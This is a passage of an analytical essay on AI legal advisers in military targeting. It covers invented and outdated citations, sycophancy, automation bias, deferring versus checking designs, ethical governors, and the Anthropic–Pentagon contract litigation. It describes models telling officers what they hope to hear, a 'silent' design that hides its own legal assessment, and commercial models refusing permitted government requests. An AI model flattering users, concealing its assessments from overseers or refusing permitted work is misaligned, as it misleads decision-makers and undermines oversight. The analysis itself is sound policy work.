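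The proposal is strongest on rules of engagement. A force may have several sets for different areas and types of mission, and a pilot or planner can easily consult an outdated one. Software is good at finding the current version, but a mistaken update would reach everyone at once.

Coppersmith's plan for teaching the system law is less convincing. He compared it to AlphaGo, the Google program that became a champion at the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. Each game has a winner, so the program could learn which moves worked. The outcome of an air strike doesn't establish whether it was legal. The records show whether the bomb hit and which rules were in force, but usually not whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. A system trained on these records could treat whatever the force had done as lawful, including its mistakes.

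Today's language models learn from text and do not need a database of air strikes. They can already save a lawyer time by finding the relevant paragraph of a manual, listing the age of every image in a folder, or drafting an opinion. But the lawyer still has to read the result. If a headquarters gives two lawyers 108 seconds per target, a half-page list of missing facts would help them more than a five-page opinion, even if the model wrote the opinion in ten seconds.

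AI could also advise units that have no lawyer with them. In recent American exercises, brigade lawyers were seldom at the tactical command post, which controls much of the fighting. But GenAI.mil and DefGPT may not help an officer like the fictional Major Casey, who had lost contact with both his lawyer and the division, because they require a connection. Casey would need a model that runs on a local machine, and in Li and colleagues' tests, the laptop-sized models complied with the law far less often than the leading ones.

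Even where a lawyer is present, an independent AI opinion could include something the lawyer missed, such as the option of striking at night. The benefit depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each overlooks a serious problem in 20% of cases. Both would miss it in only 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they always overlook the same problems. They may well share some errors, because both learn from the same manuals and articles, and no published study appears to have measured the overlap.

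### Invented and outdated sources

A language model may cite a rule or a case that does not exist. Deeks and Hollis, in *Large Language Models and International Law* (2025), warn that models may also present a rule as customary law because many texts say it is, even if states have not accepted it. When they asked ChatGPT what "national origin" means in the treaty against racial discrimination, it gave the same answer as the majority of the International Court of Justice but did not cite the court's decision. A lawyer needs that citation because a commander or a senior lawyer may ask what the answer is based on.

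A real source can also mislead if it is out of date. A model trained mainly on texts written between 2015 and 2023 might advise a patrol that the Pentagon recognises no presumption of civilian status, and cite a genuine edition of the *Law of War Manual* in support. The Pentagon reversed that position in July 2023.

A lawyer can easily detect an invented source by trying to open it, but an outdated one is harder to notice because the quotation is correct. Every legal statement the AI makes should therefore link to a dated passage in a library that the force's lawyers keep up to date, and the lawyer should read that passage before relying on the statement. If the library contains no support for a statement, the lawyer should treat the question as unanswered.

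An approved library would not remove everything the model learned elsewhere. Deeks and Hollis expect that states may publish material online to shift models' answers towards their own legal views. An adviser should therefore be wary of any answer that refers to what "most states" accept without naming them.

### Missing facts

Suppose a planner writes that an enemy command post is in an apartment block, that a night strike would probably kill two civilians, and that no better option exists. A model can apply the law correctly to this description and still give bad advice if the planner has not mentioned that the newest image is four years old. Classification makes the problem worse if users leave out secret details to stay within the system's limits.

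A firm conclusion without any questions or conditions is a warning sign. To prevent this, the request form could have required fields for the date of the newest image, who else uses the building, the expected military advantage and the alternatives considered. If a field is empty, the software should list what is missing and give no opinion. An ordinary program can enforce this, so the safeguard does not depend on the language model detecting the gap. The lawyer or an analyst still has to check that the entries are true.

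### Sycophancy

A model may also give the answer its user wants, even when it has the right facts. In the Asser Institute's example, an officer hopes that a target is clear of civilians, and the AI confirms that it is, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The institute attributes this to training. Models learn from texts that tend to be agreeable, and people give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs, so training rewards agreement.

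Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that sycophancy can harm military decisions by reinforcing the user's existing biases in the short term. Over a longer period, it may also lead an organisation to trust a system too much.

Kwik's main remedies are better design and user training. Developers can train models on examples in which someone challenges a false assumption, and penalise inaccurate agreement. Commanders can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement. Kwik considers user training necessary because developers can never completely remove models' tendency to agree with users, and he also discusses procedures to limit the harm when it appears.

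One way to check an AI's legal advice could be to ask the same question twice with different wording. The first version might read, "I believe Option B is lawful; please confirm", and the second, "A colleague believes Option B is unlawful; is she right?" If the facts are the same but the conclusion changes, the answer depends on the wording and a lawyer should disregard it. For routine use, a single neutral question that leaves out the commander's preference would be quicker.

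A model has no career to protect, as a human lawyer does, but it tends to agree with its users. If every headquarters uses the same model, that tendency affects them all, whereas two lawyers who want to please their commanders may do so in different ways.

### Automation bias

Sycophancy in a model's answers and automation bias in how people use them can reinforce each other if the model repeats a commander's opinion and the commander takes this as independent confirmation.

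High accuracy can make automation bias worse. Murray said that experimental target-recognition software reached about 98.8% accuracy, compared with the 80% that tank gunners once needed in training. At 98.8%, the software would make one error in about 83 cases, and a user might stop looking for errors before the next one. The figure concerns recognising vehicles, and legal advice is harder to score, but a lawyer who has approved 80 good drafts is also tempted to stop looking for errors.

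Time pressure adds to the problem. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on AI target recommendations and cannot fully audit them. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 contains principles for such cases but does not yet define an operational standard.

Automation bias would show up in the records as very fast approvals and hardly any changes to the AI's drafts. Perfect drafts would produce the same pattern, so a headquarters should occasionally insert a faulty draft during an exercise to see whether the lawyers catch it. In operations, the lawyer should write down a provisional view before opening the AI's opinion. This can be a single line, such as "Lawful only at night; need a newer image", and would take a few seconds.

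### Choosing the more convenient opinion

A commander whose lawyer objects to a plan can ask a chatbot for another opinion. American law protects the lawyer's independence from interference, but consulting a chatbot is not obviously interference. The commander can also ask more than once. Suppose the plan is unlawful, but one in ten of the chatbot's answers wrongly describes it as lawful. If the answers are independent, a commander who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one such answer.

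This would appear in a complete log as a series of similar questions that ends when the answer is yes, but not in a strike file that contained only the last answer. According to the Algorithm Register, DefGPT stores chats temporarily and then deletes them. That is reasonable for office work, but a tool for advice on attacks would have to keep every question and answer with the strike file.

The AI's opinion should go to the lawyer, who gives the commander one piece of advice and mentions any serious disagreement with the AI. If the lawyer is unsure, the question should go up the technical chain. Commanders also have little to gain legally from preferring the AI's opinion, because Dinstein's defence of good faith applies to reliance on a legal adviser. A commander who rejected that adviser's objection in favour of the AI's opinion would find the defence hard to invoke.

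### Confidentiality

Asking an AI system about an attack may reveal the target, the time and the source of the intelligence. *Large Language Models*, an article by the US Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda, gives a two-step test for unclassified work. The lawyer first asks whether the prompt contains controlled unclassified information. If it does, the Pentagon must have authorised the system for such information. The lawyer then asks whether using the system would meet their professional duty of confidentiality.

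An approved AI system can still expose a client's confidential information. Each service's legal corps includes prosecutors and defence counsel who may be working on the same case. If both use the same model, and it learns from prompts or lets other users see them, the prosecutor could find out the defence's plans. Several American bar authorities also advise lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information. An operational lawyer's client is the service, which can set a general policy, but a defence counsel would need the consent of the accused.

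Removing the sensitive details is not a reliable solution. DeLaCerda notes that the line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, and that answers get worse as the facts become more abstract. A question about an attack leaves out much of what the lawyer needs to assess if it omits the location, the time or the intelligence source.

A leak may show up if details from one case appear in another user's answer, but an enemy who obtained the prompts would have good reason to hide it, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand. The system should be approved for the classification level of the whole target folder, should not train on users' prompts, and should open each case only to people who need it. These limits must also cover the log, which becomes more sensitive as it grows.

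DeLaCerda thinks avoiding language models altogether may be the most prudent choice in many cases for now. But he adds that lawyers have a duty to keep up with technology, and that as models improve, refusing to use them could conflict with the duty to represent clients competently.

### A commander with no lawyer

Several of these rules depend on a lawyer reading the output, but someone in Major Casey's position cannot get a lawyer to read it. Casey could still use a local model to list the precautions to consider and the facts to check. Its answer could give him a reason to wait, look again or choose a smaller weapon. He should not treat a favourable answer as legal clearance, and the file should record that no lawyer reviewed the attack.

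This rule limits the harm from a wrong approval, but a wrong warning could also lead to deaths if Casey delays a lawful strike while the enemy is firing on his troops. He must therefore remain free to reject the warning.

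## AI that defers to the human lawyer

A deferring system applies the human lawyer's ruling on whether an attack is lawful, even if its own analysis would give a different answer. It may still do many other jobs in a headquarters, such as ranking targets or drafting orders. An AI used as a further adviser instead gives its reader a second legal opinion to weigh.

### Three designs

Suppose the lawyer in the apartment-block example mistakenly approves Option A, the daytime strike, although the night strike would bring a similar advantage with six fewer expected deaths. The three designs of planning software below would all then draft the order, and all three could be sold as deferring to the lawyer.

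| Design | What it does with the mistaken ruling | What it can do if no lawyer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling-only | Drafts the order without assessing whether A is lawful | Wait, apply an earlier ruling, or leave the question to the commander |
| Silent | Assesses A as unlawful, drafts the order anyway and shows nobody the assessment | The same, or act on its own hidden assessment |
| Dissenting | Drafts the order and tells the lawyer that B appears to make A unlawful | The same, or show the commander its concerns, marked as unreviewed |

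A ruling-only system, which defers to the lawyer only on legal rulings, is harder to build than it sounds, because software can settle a legal question without anyone noticing. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, distinguish factual determinations, such as recognising a type of vehicle, from legal ones, such as deciding that the vehicle is a military objective. The database that labelled the school in Minab a military target mixed the two. A ruling-only system that sorted targets by such labels would rely on a legal conclusion that perhaps no lawyer had reached.

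From the outside, a silent system looks the same as a ruling-only one until something goes wrong. Investigators may then find in the silent system's logs that the force's own software had identified the problem but nobody saw the warning. The main argument for silence is that lawyers have little time. If a dissenting system objected to one ruling in ten on a day with 800 targets, two lawyers would have 80 notes to read. A force could reduce the number by asking only for serious disagreements, which seems better than hiding them all.

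The force must also decide in advance what the system does when no lawyer is available, as could happen with the three senior officers who will leave the apartment block at 14:25. The system could stop, but Article 82 does not require a commander to consult a lawyer before each attack, so an automatic stop would be stricter than the law. It could apply yesterday's ruling on the same building, but that ruling may have depended on the courtyard being empty. If it used its own assessment without saying so, the commander would be following an AI legal adviser without knowing it. The most defensible default is to leave the decision with the commander, show the conditions attached to any earlier ruling, and record that no lawyer has ruled on this attack.

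### The case for deference

After a bad strike, investigators can ask the lawyer what was in the file, which options the targeting cell offered and why the lawyer approved one of them. The service can discipline the lawyer, and in Britain a civilian regulator may too. A developer can retrain a model but cannot punish it. The model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. Sari and Evans note that even the engineers who design such systems may be unable to trace how they reached an output.

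A military force needs to interpret the law consistently. If two brigades used models that required different levels of certainty before classing someone as a lawful target, one brigade might treat a man holding what could be a rifle or a spade as a target while the other treated him as a protected civilian. If both models defer to the force's lawyers, they apply the same interpretation, and a commander who disagrees with it knows whom to ask for a change.

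The third argument is that models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Sari and Evans list causes such as training data that does not match the place where a force uses the system, attacks that exploit how a model recognises patterns, and tasks outside the narrow conditions it was built for. A tired lawyer also makes mistakes, but colleagues know roughly what to expect. In Li and colleagues' tests, compressing a small model to save memory made it break the law far more often, which few would have guessed.

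This argument supports deference only if the lawyer is more reliable than the model, which no published comparison has tested. The arguments from accountability and consistency do not depend on who is right more often, so they would still hold if the model proved more reliable.

### The case against

A lawyer may be under pressure. If a government dismisses lawyers for standing in the way of orders, their successors may approve more, and an AI that defers to the lawyer will apply those approvals automatically. Staff officers with doubts can slow down, ask questions or take a concern elsewhere. If a headquarters relied on such an AI, an official who wanted a different answer would have fewer people to persuade.

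The lawyer may also be misinformed. If a lawyer approved the file on the school in Minab because it listed the building as military, a system that only follows the lawyer's rulings would have followed that one. A system that can dissent would have done better only if it had newer images and compared them with the file.

An AI that defers to a lawyer's ruling also repeats any mistake in it wherever the ruling applies. At the Iran campaign's average of about 342 targets a day, a mistaken ruling that affected one target in 50 would affect about 7 a day, or nearly 70 if the correction took ten days. Human lawyers could all make the same mistake, but some would probably decide differently, and the inconsistency might prompt someone to ask who was right. A deferring system removes that inconsistency, but once someone discovered the mistake, the corrected ruling would also reach every headquarters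 at once.

An AI system that defers to the lawyer but records its disagreement still provides some warning. It cannot protect the lawyer from pressure, and the lawyer may dismiss its notes, but the strike file would show that there was a reason to review the decision.

### Whose ruling? The boat strikes

This section has so far assumed that the system has only one lawyer to follow. But Colonel Paul Meagher, Southern Command's staff judge advocate, reportedly objected to the boat strikes that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) later approved. If the military had been using a deferring system to plan the strikes, its designers would have had to choose whose ruling it followed.

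| Authority | Effect on the boat strikes | Consequence of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judge advocate | The system stops helping if Meagher rules the strikes unlawful | A regional lawyer gains something close to a veto, which American military lawyers do not have |
| Commander | The system helps with whatever the commander orders | The lawyer's ruling no longer limits the system |
| Pentagon's general counsel | The system follows the department's chief lawyer | All commands get one reading, from a political appointee whom the OLC can overrule |
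| Office of Legal Counsel | The system supports the strikes once it has the opinion | The system matches the executive branch's own ranking, and an error at the top reaches every command |

The instruction "follow the staff judge advocate" is ambiguous. At Southern Command, Meagher reportedly objected to the campaign, but the staff judge advocate at Joint Special Operations Command reportedly considered the second strike of 2 September lawful. They may have been answering different questions. Even so, a system set to follow the local lawyer could have refused to plan the campaign at one headquarters and, at the other, helped to kill the two survivors.

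Having the AI follow the commander is the simplest choice, and it reflects the rule that commanders decide. But the AI would then draft the order even if the commander chose an option the lawyer had called unlawful, so describing it as deferring to legal advice would be misleading.

The general counsel could settle differences between commands faster than the Justice Department could. But once the general counsel disagreed with a regional lawyer's objection, it would no longer affect what the software does, even though the objection was based on knowledge of the actual plan.

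The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is the obvious body for an American system to defer to, because its opinions bind the human lawyers too. But deferring to the OLC would not have solved the problem on 2 September, when the first strike took place three days before the office finished its opinion. The system would have had to stop if it required a signed opinion, and if it accepted an official's word about the likely conclusion, it would have been deferring to that official.

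Secrecy would have caused trouble even after the opinion was finished. Few people had seen it, so the system's operators would probably have had to enter its conclusion without its reasoning. An instruction such as "strikes on these boats are lawful" does not specify whether that still holds once a boat has capsized and two men are clinging to it. The OLC's view that the drugs are a military target does not by itself settle the question, but a system given only the instruction might treat the question as settled.

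The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can also withdraw an opinion. An AI system that followed the OLC in 2003 would have applied John Yoo's interrogation opinion for nine months, despite the uniformed lawyers' memos against it, until the OLC told the Pentagon to stop relying on it. Such a system should at least record which authorities disagreed with an opinion, so that if the opinion is withdrawn, a later reader can find every operation that depended on it.

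Other states would need a different list. A British system would probably put the Attorney General at the top, and a coalition system would have to specify which country's ruling covers which personnel. The British defence ministry's main guidance on AI would give a developer little help. Sari and Evans count nearly 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in its section on legal and ethical questions.

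### Where a person's reliance ends

People in an armed force also act on legal conclusions others have reached. A drone pilot does not investigate before each flight whether a cartel is an organised armed group, and an operation would stall if everyone did.

Relying on a lawyer's advice does not protect a person who obeys a manifestly unlawful order. It also offers little protection if the person knows something the lawyer did not, or if the lawyer was answering a different question. The commentary published with the American court-martial rules says that a lawyer's advice is not by itself a defence, though relying on a pronouncement by an authorised official or agency may be. An OLC opinion could therefore protect a service member better than a brigade lawyer's approval.

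Developers could give a deferring system similar limits, but some are much easier to program than others. If the lawyer approved a strike expected to kill 2 people and a new estimate gives 12, ordinary software can suspend the ruling and send it back to the lawyer. The lawyer can also enter the target, time and weapon the ruling covers, so that nobody applies it to a second strike. But detecting a manifestly unlawful order requires a legal assessment, which a ruling-only system does not make. A silent or dissenting system could make one, but it would no longer be purely deferential if it refused to continue.

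People also have a personal reason to notice these limits, because a court may punish them for going too far. Software lacks that reason, so the officers who decide when the system should defer cannot treat its compliance as evidence that the order was lawful.

### What the companies agreed with the Pentagon

A similar argument broke out in 2026 over the Pentagon's contracts for commercial AI. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The phrase does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the government's lawyers decide first, with the OLC as the highest authority among them, and a company that disagrees would have to go to court, probably without seeing the classified facts.

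Anthropic objected to part of this. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said it supported all other lawful national security uses.

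In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defended the two exceptions by arguing that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He did not base the exceptions on a claim that the uses were illegal. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

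Hegseth replied on 27 February that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, complained in a memo that Anthropic's terms went "beyond what is in the law" and that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations.

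Michael later traced the second complaint to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander with 15 minutes to act could reasonably object to that. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. It also found that the company couldn't see how the department used Claude or shut down a deployed model, so the limits existed only as written terms.

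OpenAI reached a deal with the department on 27 February, the same day as Hegseth's order. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so on these words alone it could narrow the ban by changing that policy. The Decoder objected that "all lawful use" left "plenty of wiggle room".

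OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's answer, because it dates one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, to 25 January 2023 but gives no date in the clause on human control. On 2 March OpenAI added firmer language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

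| | Anthropic's proposed terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to law and policy |
| Who decides first what is lawful | The government | The government |
| How the company can enforce its limits | Through the contract only | Through safety software it runs itself, its own cleared staff and the right to terminate |
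| Would the limits have covered the boat strikes? | No, if people chose and approved the targets | Probably not, on the same condition |

OpenAI therefore accepted the department's phrase but kept more practical control than Anthropic had, because it runs the model in its own cloud and can update the software that screens its use. Neither company reserved the right to decide whether an attack complies with IHL. If the OLC approved an operation and an officer approved each target, both companies' terms would have left the dispute between Meagher and the OLC to the government.

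A contract does not determine how a model responds. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. A military user whose contract covers all lawful uses could still get a refusal if the model's training led it to treat a request as harmful.

### The Anthropic rulings

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026, the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the narrower statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the ruling gave too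 little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader 2018 statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could not change a deployed model, but the majority reasoned that the company shaped each new version through training and that the department could not keep using old ones. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority held that the law depends on Anthropic's conduct, whatever its reasons.

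Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as targeting deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation.

Under the majority's reading, a developer who trained a model to refuse apparently unlawful strikes might risk exclusion if the department considered those strikes authorised, whatever the developer's motive. A system that stated its objection and then followed the human lawyer's ruling would carry less risk, because it would not deny the department any function. However, the case concerned contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and no court has yet applied the statute to a model that refuses an order on legal grounds.

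The government welcomed the outcome it had sought since the spring. In April, when the same appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing when last updated on 16 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely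 because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 statute in force.

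## AI that checks the human lawyer

A checking system reviews the lawyer's ruling on an attack and flags any mistakes it finds. Planning software can be built to flag objections to rulings too, but it also helps carry them out. A checking system only reviews rulings, so a force can buy it from a different supplier, keep it away from the staff who plan attacks, and send its flags to someone other than the lawyer. No armed force appears to have announced one. The closest thing is a Maven feature, added by Palantir after the Minab strike, that re-examines the intelligence behind a target but not the legal advice.

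### Designing the check

Suppose again that the lawyer mistakenly approves Option A, the daytime strike on the apartment block. A check before the attack could save six lives, because the commander can still switch to the night strike. But the system can use only what is in the file, and it has to finish before the target leaves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chooses a faster way of attacking cannot cite lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. If so, a force could hardly defend skipping a feasible check on the grounds that it would slow the campaign.

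A check after the attack comes too late to protect the people in the building, but it can take a week and draw on better evidence, such as photographs of the damage and reports of casualties. The reviewer still has to judge the ruling by what the attacker could have expected beforehand. Later checks are best at finding recurring mistakes, such as a lawyer's habit of treating the limit of 5 expected deaths as a rule of IHL.

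Software can easily check every attack, but people have to review the ones it flags. Checking only a random 5% would save them work, but if 4 of 984 approved attacks were unlawful, the sample would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. Random sampling is more useful for testing the AI. Senior lawyers can learn what it overlooks by carefully re-examining a random selection of attacks, including some that it passed.

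People can ignore a flag. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, though it is unclear who or what gave the warnings. Software that could stop an attack would be harder to ignore, but it would have a veto that American military lawyers lack. A middle course would let the commander override a flag only after writing a sentence to explain why.

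The designers also have to decide who receives the flags.

| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | Knows the file and can correct a mistake within minutes | May be slow to accept criticism of their own ruling |
| Senior lawyers in the technical chain | Do not work for the local commander and can compare brigades | May share the lawyer's reading of the law, and political leaders can replace them |
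| An inspector general | Sits outside both chains and can investigate | Usually acts after the attack |
| A legislature | Does not answer to the defence ministry and can change the law or the budget | Learns of problems late, and members may divide along party lines |

The flag on Option A should go to the lawyer first, and to a senior lawyer if the first one rejects it. An inspector general or a legislature could receive totals and patterns, which are less urgent and easier to share without revealing a target.

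None of these recipients is completely independent. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and by statute the Secretary of Defense can block the inspector general's work on sensitive operational plans, though Congress must be told. The 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, also requires the secretary to tell Congress soon after removing a Judge Advocate General, and to give a reason. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) describes this clause in the act's compromise text.

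### The ethical governor and minimal refusal

In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out a design for armed robots in a report funded by the US Army. Its best-known part was the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software in the robot would propose an attack, and the governor would test the proposal before any weapon fired. It would allow the attack only if no rule prohibited it and at least one rule, such as an order to engage enemy forces in a certain area, required it. It would then look for the weapon and firing position that could destroy the target with the least damage to the surroundings.

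Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation in 2009. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, much as an American drone had in Afghanistan in 2006, and the governor blocked it from firing. An operator could override the governor but had to take explicit responsibility for doing so.

The simulation left out the hardest parts. The governor did not have to identify the cemetery or the fighters from a blurred image, and the programmers supplied the values it used to weigh damage against military need. Developers still rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI, according to *Designing Lawful Military AI* by Assaad and Dorsey (2025), who suspect that such safeguards are not technically possible. The governor does not appear to have gone beyond research prototypes. Arkin's group later adapted it for a robot that would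 step in when a conversation between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver went badly.

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian researchers, proposed something much narrower about a decade after Arkin's report. Their "minimally-just" AI would recognise a short list of clearly protected things, such as a Red Cross emblem, a hospital or a person surrendering, and stop the weapon from attacking them. People would remain responsible for every other legal question, so an attack that the AI did not stop could still be unlawful.

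The short list avoids most arguments about proportionality. It also means the system couldn't help with Option A, because an apartment block has no emblem and the mistake is overlooking the night strike. The system might have helped the two men clinging to the hull on 2 September 2025 if its designers had included shipwreck on the list. An enemy could break the law by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks to exploit the system's refusals, so an operator would need some way to override them.

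Scholz then led Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian research centre with government funding. The centre supported Athena AI, a company whose software points out protected people and objects to the operator. This version of the proposal only alerts the operator, whereas Galliott and Scholz intended the weapon itself to refuse targets. No state appears to have announced a weapon that does so.

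### How many flags would be right

Suppose a force proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are unlawful. The lawyer stops 16 of those and approves the rest, leaving 984 attacks, 4 of them unlawful. An AI then checks all 984, flagging 90% of the unlawful attacks and, by mistake, 5% of the lawful ones. These figures are invented and assume that everyone agrees which attacks are unlawful, although experts often disagree.

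| | AI catches 90% of what the lawyer missed | AI shares the lawyer's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attacks flagged, out of 4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Lawful attacks flagged, out of 980 | 49 | 49 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 15 | 1 in 50 |
| Unlawful attacks with no flag | 0.4 | 3 |

Most flags are wrong even though the AI is accurate, because the lawyer has already removed most of the unlawful attacks. If the same AI had checked all 1,000 proposals before the lawyer saw them, it would have flagged 18 unlawful attacks and 49 lawful ones, so more than a quarter of its flags would have been right. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but the figure would overstate how useful the system is as a second check.

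The flags are still worth reading even if only one in 15 identifies an unlawful attack, because a senior lawyer who picked approved attacks at random would find an unlawful one about once in 246 tries. Even the AI that shares the lawyer's blind spots does better than random picking, but it misses three of the four unlawful attacks.

Real rates could be worse than these. If the system made errors as often as the best model without a checklist in Li and colleagues' small experiment, it would catch about 3 of the 4 unlawful attacks and wrongly flag about 150 lawful ones, so only one flag in 54 would be right. That model raised no false alarms with the experts' checklist, but the experiment included only 13 lawful plans, too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of 20%. Rates can also change with conditions. According to Just Security, an early version of Maven correctly identified tanks 60%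 of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow.

The lawyer and the AI are likely to miss some of the same errors, such as a wrong label on a building, because they read the same file. The risk grows if the model that checks the lawyer also helps to find the targets. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that a government version of Grok contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. A checking system that also ran on Grok could repeat an earlier error and appear to confirm it.

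Using different evidence would reduce this risk more than using a different supplier. Three members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the school in Minab, that could have meant an analyst looking at a recent photograph. The rule would help less with Option A, where the facts are right but the lawyer has overlooked an alternative.

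### What this means for a power to stop attacks

If the more accurate AI could stop attacks, it would halt about 53 to prevent 3 or 4 unlawful ones. Some of the 49 lawful attacks it halted would be against enemies firing on the force's own troops, and a delay could get people killed. If a lawyer needed 18 minutes to review each halted attack, the reviews would take about 16 hours, or two-thirds of the time that two lawyers on 12-hour shifts have in a day. Some targets would be gone before a lawyer finished the review.

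The AI that shares the lawyer's blind spots would cause almost as much delay and prevent only one unlawful attack. In either case, the force would probably let commanders override the system. After seeing it proved wrong 14 times out of 15, many commanders would override it out of habit. Its power to stop an attack would then work like a flag, except that it would take longer to dismiss.

For half of the stops to be right, the more accurate AI would have to flag only about 0.4% of lawful attacks instead of 5%. A broad legal assessment is unlikely to reach that rate soon, but a narrow rule might. Software could halt an attack if the target is on the no-strike list, or if the attack no longer matches what the lawyer approved, for example because the aircraft is about to hit a different building. Checking these conditions requires little or no legal reasoning, which was also the attraction of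 the list that Galliott and Scholz proposed.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* takes a similar approach. A commander would set limits on the time, area and targets of an AI-enabled weapon. If the weapon could not complete an attack within those limits, it would have to break off the attack until people had evaluated the problem. Because a person would have set the limits, a false alarm would usually come from a wrong sensor reading or estimate, which people can check faster than a disputed point of law.

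### Would lawyers write less candidly?

A lawyer who knows that software will check every opinion may write to pass the check. Lawyers could add more qualifications to their opinions and give their most useful advice, such as "I am not sure this is lawful", in private conversation instead of in writing.

Lawyers already write for readers who may criticise them later, including senior lawyers and investigators, so the check would add to an existing pressure. A force can limit the check to the strike file and the lawyer's final ruling, because the system does not need drafts or private conversations between lawyers. The force could also keep flags out of performance reports, so that no lawyer loses a promotion because of many false alarms.

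Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* requires the Pentagon to model its reports of AI incidents on such systems. The comparison is imperfect because pilots choose to report themselves, whereas a checking system would report the lawyer. The aviation system also gives no protection for crimes, and a military version could not promise protection to a lawyer who knowingly approved a war crime. For ordinary mistakes, this reply is fairly convincing.

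### Could the state retune the system?

The government that owns a checking system can change what it flags. In 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed in three experiments how easily someone could make a robot built to help people behave competitively or aggressively instead. With a language model, an official may only need to add a sentence to its standing instructions, for example that strikes on suspected drug boats are lawful. Hardly anyone would notice the new sentence, whereas dismissing a Judge Advocate General makes the news.

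The best reply is to make changes to the system visible. An outside body such as the inspector general could test it on a fixed set of perhaps 200 cases after every update. If a system that used to call an attack on shipwrecked survivors unlawful now approved it, the inspectors would want to know why. They would have to keep the cases secret, or the developers could train the system to pass.

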